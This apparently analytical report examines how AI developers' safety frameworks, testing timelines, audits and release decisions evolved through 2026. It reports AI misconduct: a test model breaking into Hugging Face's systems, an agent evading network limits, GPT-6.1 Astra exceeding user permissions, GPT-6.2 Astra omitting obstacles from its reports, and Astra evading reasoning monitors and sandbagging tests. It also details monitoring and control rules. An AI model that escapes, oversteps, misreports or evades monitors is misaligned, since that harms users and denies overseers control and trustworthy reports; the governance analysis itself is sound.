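On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023, but OpenAI had already replaced its main limits on release and development in 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company acted because Astra might be Critical and because, during a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

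OpenAI promised a framework that would cover training and deployment together, but set no date for it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

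Some of the interim rules are more precise than anything in the 2025 text. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

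This rule specifies what to measure, who must act and how quickly, and it requires a pause if the result is unclear. It doesn't say when work can restart, and schedule pressure could still affect how sensitive the detectors are. If the detectors raise 100 top-level alarms a week and the teams can't resolve five of them in time, researchers will lose work five times a week and have a good reason to ask for fewer alarms. An outsider would need to see the detector settings to tell whether a drop in alarms came from safer models or less sensitive detectors.

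The requirement also applies only above a certain level of capability, so it offers no protection when a developer wrongly judges a model to be below that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

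In September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the work is safe enough, but OpenAI called safety cases "aspirational" and its guidelines initial.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's Senate Bill 53. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document covers harms from a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the one for severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI makes a material change to the document, it must publish the change and its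 reasons within 30 days.

Its top tier for cyberattacks copies the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the company hasn't abandoned the halt. But a regulator might find it hard to enforce an instruction that appears only in the voluntary framework.

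In 2023 OpenAI put a Preparedness team in charge of the tests and of a monthly risk report. The 2025 version of its release rules gives that team no duties. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned models to safety levels, each with its own requirements for security and release. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could meet those requirements. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

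The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause on rivals six months later, but also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

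Anthropic changed the rules again on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. That model was the first to launch under Anthropic's third safety level, which required security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model. The amendment removed the most sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the company had to withstand, leaving that threat to the next security level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that weakening a requirement just before having to meet it defeats the purpose of such a policy.

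Anthropic could defend the change because stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is very difficult, and the earlier wording may have required more than the company intended. It also applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. But a company that finds a requirement too strict can say so months before a launch. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the earlier requirement on 22 May, so it is unclear how much the amendment mattered.

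In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The company now relies more on publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main reasons, which Karnofsky also gave in defending the rewrite, are careless rivals, inconclusive tests and the pressure that unachievable requirements put on staff.

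The critics' best reply is that the original promise was made for exactly this situation. In 2023 Anthropic knew that it had competitors and that stopping would put it at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage justifies dropping the promise once it arrives, the promise could only have held while it was easy to keep. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, which can arise even if Anthropic was sincere.

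Karnofsky's argument about tests is harder to dismiss. If evaluators can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold will either stop safe models or miss dangerous ones. But that is a reason to write better thresholds or to pause for a limited time to gather evidence, and neither requires giving up unilateral pauses altogether. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by late 2026.

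### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It said the company would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests, if a model neared a critical capability level before protections were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition covers the whole framework, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

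Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company stops developing a model rated Critical and doesn't release one rated High until it has reduced the risk. These instructions are clear, but a model is Critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta can argue that its own doesn't meet this definition, so the definition has the same effect as a clause on rivals.

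xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took about six. It set numerical limits, which are easy to check. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, so a measurable threshold isn't necessarily a demanding one.

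### How the texts compare as stop criteria

| Part | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Written descriptions, with details of tests to follow | Written descriptions, with test scores as a guide | Written descriptions, with tests for each level |
| Decider | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
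| Waiver | None described | Clause on rivals | Emergencies, later also rivals |
| Amendment | Company leaders decide, after a written case for and against | Company leaders decide, after internal advisers make a recommendation | Board approval, after consulting a separate trust |
| Restart | Score falls to a stated level | OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | Required safeguards are in place |

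OpenAI's 2023 text has the best restart condition, although it relied on a poor test. Anthropic's earlier versions were harder to amend on paper, but the change of May 2025 shows that board approval doesn't prevent a late revision. Version 3 doesn't promise unilateral pauses, so it can't be judged on waivers or restart conditions for them. None of the texts in the table delays a loosened rule until after the next launch, the simple protection that Kydland and Prescott's work suggests. OpenAI's 2025 version is dated 15 April, and the company released its reasoning model o3 the next day. OpenAI noted that this was the first launch under the new version.

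### Learning or loosening

Developers may have revised their rules because they learned that the early ones were badly designed, or they may have relaxed them as their models approached the thresholds. The timing of some changes is suspicious, but timing alone is weak evidence, because a company learns most about a threshold when a model gets near it. OpenAI rated o3 below High in every category, so the new rule on safeguards for High models did not determine whether o3 could launch.

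Counting the changes can't settle whether schedule pressure caused them, either. Five of the seven OpenAI revisions in the table loosened the rules. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten them, at least five of seven would loosen them about 23% of the time. Someone else might also count different changes. And if the first rules were deliberately cautious, revisions based only on what developers had learned would mostly loosen them.

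Some of the changes seem to reflect learning, whatever the companies' motives. OpenAI's new method of testing safeguards fixed a real mistake, and the company credited Meta and Anthropic for ideas it had borrowed. Its new definition of Critical in cybersecurity made that awkward rating easier to reach. The case that a company loosened its rules is stronger where it removed a burdensome obligation without offering a better test in its place. For example, OpenAI replaced audits that "will" happen with outside testing "when available and feasible," and Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders.

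Applying the old rule to the new model would give better evidence. If Claude Opus 4 would have failed the security standard in force on 13 May 2025, the amendment removed an obstacle to the launch, even if the company had good reasons for it; otherwise, the amendment made no difference to the launch. Each time a developer changes a rule, it could publish the model's results under both the old and new versions.

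Dated drafts would also help show whether a rule change reflects learning. That is more likely if the change was proposed six months before the relevant test results than a week after them. OpenAI's 2023 rules required staff who proposed a change to summarise the evidence for and against it. Any such summaries for the 2025 revision would show which arguments the company considered and whether a launch date was among them.

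Researchers could also compare changes in thresholds that a model is about to reach with changes in thresholds that are still far off. Lessons from the general progress of AI research should affect both, while a wish to keep a launch date should mainly loosen the nearer ones. Researchers will be able to make this comparison when OpenAI releases the next version of its rules, particularly if the company publishes its Critical standard for AI research before it has a model that might need to meet it.

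## Insider accounts and outside audits of AI safety testing

A developer's published documents may not show that a test was shortened, so most of what outsiders know about rushed testing comes from staff and testers who spoke to journalists. Auditors instead compare what companies publish with what they promised.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing its Preparedness Framework. That July, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

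Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week was enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach. Critics and defenders agree that the testing period was one week, so that fact is fairly secure. They disagree about whether it was long enough, and neither side offered evidence that would settle the question.

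The party looks bad but is weak evidence, because there would have been a launch to celebrate whatever the tests found. In April the representative had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the cutoff model, such a fallback plan removes much of the loss from acting on a bad result, because the company still keeps its date. But the plan only works if testers have time to find the problem and reviewers have time to think about it. The team had warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have limited time with the results.

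Two former employees described a wider pattern. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". Both had chosen to leave, which may have affected their views. Saunders left in February, so he did not witness the GPT-4o tests, but his remark suggests that OpenAI had also rushed earlier ones.

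OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks, which is a better response to a complaint about too few testers than to one about too little time.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers also had fewer resources, according to the summary of the story in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless".

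When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum testing time. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Insiders can therefore describe their own deadlines reliably without knowing whether colleagues tested the same model for longer.

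The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the decline. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many later releases were updates to models that OpenAI had already studied. Computers also do more of the testing now. OpenAI says it spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, searching automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. That search would take less than three days on 10,000 such chips.

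People can't speed up their work in the same way. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of testing times by miclchen, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected to need a long time to develop the experiments. A short testing window therefore does the most damage to tests that still have to be developed, and a new kind of danger usually needs a new test.

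### What outside testers got in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected more recent figures in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked developers for the longest period of continuous access they had given any outside tester before release. OpenAI (for GPT-5.5) and Google DeepMind (for Gemini 3.1 Pro) both chose the range of more than two weeks but no more than three.

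METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks, as miclchen notes. The testing periods for both of the 2026 models were shorter than that.

| Model | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Safety testing in general |
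| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | Tests under the Preparedness Framework |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Four weeks | METR's access |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Two to three weeks | Longest access for any outside tester |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Two to three weeks | Longest access for any outside tester |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend, but they show that by 2026 outside testers had weeks rather than days, at least in the best case. Nobody has published comparable figures for the companies' own staff. The insider accounts of rushed testing all concern OpenAI, but that may be because its staff talk more, so the lack of such accounts about other developers isn't evidence that they test for longer.

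When outside tests take place matters as much as how long they last. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5.5 finished only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Meta said its outside tests came before wide internal deployment. If a model might sabotage research or escape from the company's computers, tests that end after staff have started using it come too late to prevent that.

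Outsiders may also test something different from what the public gets. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI reports that it released the same version of the model that went through its last round of tests. Both statements can be true, because the safeguards include monitors and filters outside the model. But the incomplete check was important, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High for biology and cybersecurity, so its release depended on those safeguards.

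Outside testers can speak less freely than anonymous employees. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post, as METR disclosed at the top. In an earlier report, METR said OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. Readers can take such an arrangement into account, but they can't know what a tester chose to leave out.

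### Late and missing reports

A system card lets outsiders check a launch decision only if it is published in time. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch. Until then, the public could use the model but couldn't compare the full safety test results with OpenAI's release rule.

Two releases in spring 2025 drew more criticism. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published the first model card for it, Google's name for a system card, on 16 April. Google explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying the model didn't need a separate one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Both companies kept their launch dates and described their models in ways that let them delay or skip the report.

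The practice had improved by 2026, at least for the best-known releases. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card alongside a limited preview of the model. METR's evaluation came out on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Companies also revise cards more openly. For example, the GPT-5.5 card includes a note saying that OpenAI added information on 24 April (OpenAI, 2026).

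California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including any part outside testers played, by the time they launch a new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar rules. A developer that released this information three months late would now risk breaking the law, in addition to any commitment it had made to publish on time.

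The legal duty covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, so a developer can still argue that a release is neither. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro, not Gemini 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. The model card for 3.1 Pro refers readers to the earlier model's report for details. Google also made what it calls very minor changes to 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and didn't mention them in the card's summary. This may be reasonable for a small update, but Google itself decides whether an update is small.

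Some developers publish no such report. Of the nine flagship models in the 2026 index, four (from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral) had no published details of tests for biological or chemical dangers.

Cards can also show which tests a company left out. None of the nine flagships had an uplift trial, which is slow to run. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed, so the company had less reason to expect a surprise, and the omission may not have been due to schedule pressure.

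### Scoring the White House promises

The largest audit of whether AI companies kept their promises covers the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

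The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no company meeting all three requirements, the average couldn't exceed 20.8%.

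OpenAI ranked first in an audit whose evidence covered the year of the GPT-4o launch. It got full marks for internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The audit covered whether companies had done this testing and which risks they tested for, but not how long they spent on it. It also excluded leaks and press reports, so the Washington Post's account couldn't affect the score. OpenAI could have kept its promise to test while rushing the tests, because the promise didn't specify how long they should take.

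A zero is also hard to interpret. Companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of compliance, except under the commitment on public reporting, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published the reason for every score, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the results.

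### Grades from expert panels

The July 2026 index covers more ground and relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and each gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades on a scale on which an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allow a rough comparison over a year:

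| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.23 | 0.65 |

Anthropic's score barely changed in the year it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although the reviewers severely criticised that decision. The score is an average over six areas, so it can hide the loss of the promise that matters most for a launch decision. The indicators and the panel also changed between editions, so small differences in score mean little.

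The index also covers more than safety practice. It assesses companies on whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence and whether they answered the institute's own survey. A developer could reasonably object that the first is a political opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four companies didn't answer the survey. All four scored below all five that did. If answering were unrelated to the scores, that would happen by chance once in 126 times. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps the answers supply evidence that earns marks. The institute accepts that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure.

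Unlike Wang and colleagues, it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

### Auditors with inside access

METR has started to look at evidence that companies don't publish. In spring 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company had judged its models' abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits. Another month with the same tests would have added almost nothing, because testers needed harder ones, and work on those would have had to start long before the launch.

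This finding is more useful than a letter grade because it identifies the evidence behind a particular decision. METR (2026) also published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, after Anthropic planned changes to its report. But Anthropic chose to invite the reviewers, and a company with something to hide could choose not to. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

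In November 2026 METR reported on another visit to Anthropic, for which it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. The report didn't audit the company's promises, though news coverage called METR an independent monitoring group. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

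That speed makes any fixed testing period a larger share of the time between advances. If an advance that used to take six months now takes three, a four-week test takes up about 31% of that time instead of about 15%. Even a company that has never shortened a test will feel more pressure to do so.

### Whether more time would have changed a decision

Neither the insiders nor the auditors can say what OpenAI would have found with another month of testing GPT-4o. Shorter tests are more likely to miss rare failures, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but a model may have no serious failures, and managers may launch despite the failures testers find.

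Developers could partly answer the question by continuing the same tests after launch and recording when they find each problem. OpenAI did something similar from 23 April to 22 June 2026, when it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeats the safeguards on all five of the challenge's biology questions. Attackers had 60 days, compared with the two to three weeks that outside testers had before release. A winning entry in the sixth week would suggest that the pre-release tests were too short to find a real weakness, while no winner would suggest that the shorter window made little difference for that particular risk. But participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings, so the public can't make the comparison unless OpenAI publishes the dates and results.

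## AI models delayed, restricted or cancelled after test results

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, run and retrain on their own computers. The release had been planned for about a week later. Altman wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

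Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model because anyone can train them away. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers therefore tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, for instance by rewarding it for breaking into practice systems. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both fields and did worse than o3, which the company already offered to customers. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August.

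Altman postponed the model to get more test results, and the retrained model then scored below the High threshold. The 25-day delay shows that OpenAI was willing to move a date it had nearly announced in order to finish testing. It doesn't show what the company would have done if the retrained model had scored High. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay, because the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the postponement.

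### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

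OpenAI had not publicly committed itself to a launch date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the timing of the release as unclear and quoted a White House official who said the company had volunteered its plan to delay. (The government had prompted the delay of the previous model, GPT-5.6.)

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, and that engineers used the time to secure the training systems. The pause, which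 is the best-known part of the stop, therefore seems to have been a response to an accident with another model, although the framework might soon have required something similar.

OpenAI's largest planned training run, intended for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. The company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and launched the model on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that OpenAI promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. The model's strongest cybersecurity abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

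OpenAI lifted its largest hold four days before it issued the rating that is supposed to trigger a halt. It may have acted early, applying the consequences of a Critical rating as soon as it couldn't rule one out, which would be stricter than its framework requires. Or it may have waited to issue the rating until its safeguards were ready. A company that chooses when to issue a rating can do this every time, so that the rating never stops anything. The dates fit both explanations, but a record of when the evaluators finished each test would help to distinguish them.

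It is also debatable whether work on Astra stopped. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate controls. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and moved paused jobs one at a time into environments that met the new requirements, starting with safety and alignment work. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still paused. OpenAI can argue that this followed the framework, since it had specified the controls and was applying them, but it had also chosen those controls itself.

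### The evidence for releasing Astra

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin and found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-defended web browser and, in a separate attack, gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

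OpenAI had to protect against attackers misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions without permission. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters around the model, applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts and restricted advanced cybersecurity work. To catch unauthorised actions, it began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools, much as it monitors use internally. The monitors can stop a task automatically, and OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

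The table gives some of the results that OpenAI published before the launch and in the system card:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, despite attempts to trick it | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked systems outside its task during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
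| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed hidden malicious instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI ran the first four tests without some of the protections that customers' sessions have, so real failure rates should be lower. In the office test, for example, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0% once the models had instructions on when to ask for approval. The hacking problems in the second test resembled those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote that test after the break-in and says it did not train Astra specifically to pass it.

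These are large improvements, but they compare Astra with a less dangerous model. A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards than one rated High, and the results don't show how much stronger. In the first test, the share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier rate. If, hypothetically, each success with Astra did ten times as much harm as one with Sol, the expected harm would still double. OpenAI would need some real estimate of this kind to conclude that its safeguards were sufficient, and one can't be derived from the figures in the table.

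Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated the 8.5% in the last row for attackers who try 15 times. OpenAI's own tests found an average failure rate of about 0.2%. The two tests used different attacks, so repeated attempts may not explain the whole difference, but a customer whose agent reads hostile web pages all day would care more about the higher figure.

One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring, had become weaker. It relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The company stressed that these were adversarial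 tests and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. That is a reasonable defence if the model behaves as well in real work as it does in tests, but the monitors exist for cases where it doesn't. OpenAI did not say how much weaker they could have become before it would have delayed the launch.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but gave up the plan on 28 September. The Associated Press reported that the release was delayed (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while AFP reported that the company would not release the model (*OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

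OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which delayed the upgrade that customers would have received. OpenAI said it would not release Astra to the public, but would put the same base model (the network before reinforcement learning) through more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models, according to 鲍's *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's original report. The company lost the reinforcement learning it had done for Astra but could keep using the base model.

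Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, said the model had got worse at being honest and at staying within what users have permitted, which OpenAI calls "scope authorization". *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Journal's report that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The overreach may have come from the same change that made the model more useful. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, and that keeping a model within its permissions can make it too passive when it meets resistance. A model that gives up at the first obstacle would easily pass a stop criterion that measured only overreach, so the criterion would also need a minimum standard for finishing tasks. OpenAI said it would investigate every stage of development, including whether its reinforcement learning had rewarded the wrong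 behaviour.

The decision was separate from the training pause that OpenAI had announced a week earlier. OpenAI paused the training after an agent got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and 鲍 reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved. News stories that present the two events together can make them look like one application of the same rule.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing bar

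OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports results much like those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but the new model more often left known obstacles out of its reports. For example, an agent might say it has finished a piece of software without mentioning that it couldn't run one of the checks. This closely resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

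The two decisions can still be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, or may have made false statements where the later model only left things out. GPT-6.1 Astra also had the second fault, overreach. But the standard may have changed during those 50 days, and outsiders can't check because they don't have a full set of GPT-6.1 Astra results to compare with its successor's card.

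Jain called the bar "extremely high", but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure to compare the results with, either then or with GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest thing to a written criterion is the company's set of blocking alignment evaluations, which govern internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed one of these, but Jain didn't mention them and was describing a decision about public release.

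Her references to regression suggest that a new model had to perform at least as well as the previous one. Such a rule is simple, but a strict version would be impractical. If OpenAI ran 20 independent tests and blocked any model that did significantly worse than its predecessor on even one, at the usual 5% level, a new model exactly as safe as the old one would fail 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Managers would soon be granting waivers routinely.

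A looser version allows standards to drift. If each new model may misreport its work 10% more often than the one before, the rate can nearly double after seven releases, though no single release looks much worse than the last. NASA's engineers judged O-ring damage similarly, comparing each flight with the previous ones. OpenAI could avoid both problems by choosing a few of the most important tests, such as honesty about finished work, and publishing a fixed maximum failure rate for each before training ends.

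### Claude Mythos

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic faced a problem like Astra's. Its Claude Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company first gave access to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety.

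The restriction fits the danger because vetting keeps out strangers who want help with an attack. The restriction also gave defenders time to repair flaws first. Four months is a long time in this industry, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are no more than a few months apart.

But a restricted release isn't the same as a four-month stop. The selected organisations could use Mythos during that time, and restricting outside access doesn't by itself prevent a developer's own staff from using a model to build the next one. A developer short of computing power might also want to limit access to an expensive model for a while. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's general conduct. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures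 that outsiders can't easily see.

The restriction is also hard to credit to a written rule. By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own at certain thresholds, and Amodei cited the Mythos decision as evidence of the company's good choices. Good choices are valuable, but customers and governments can rely on them less than on a rule, because the next chief executive could choose differently.

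### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

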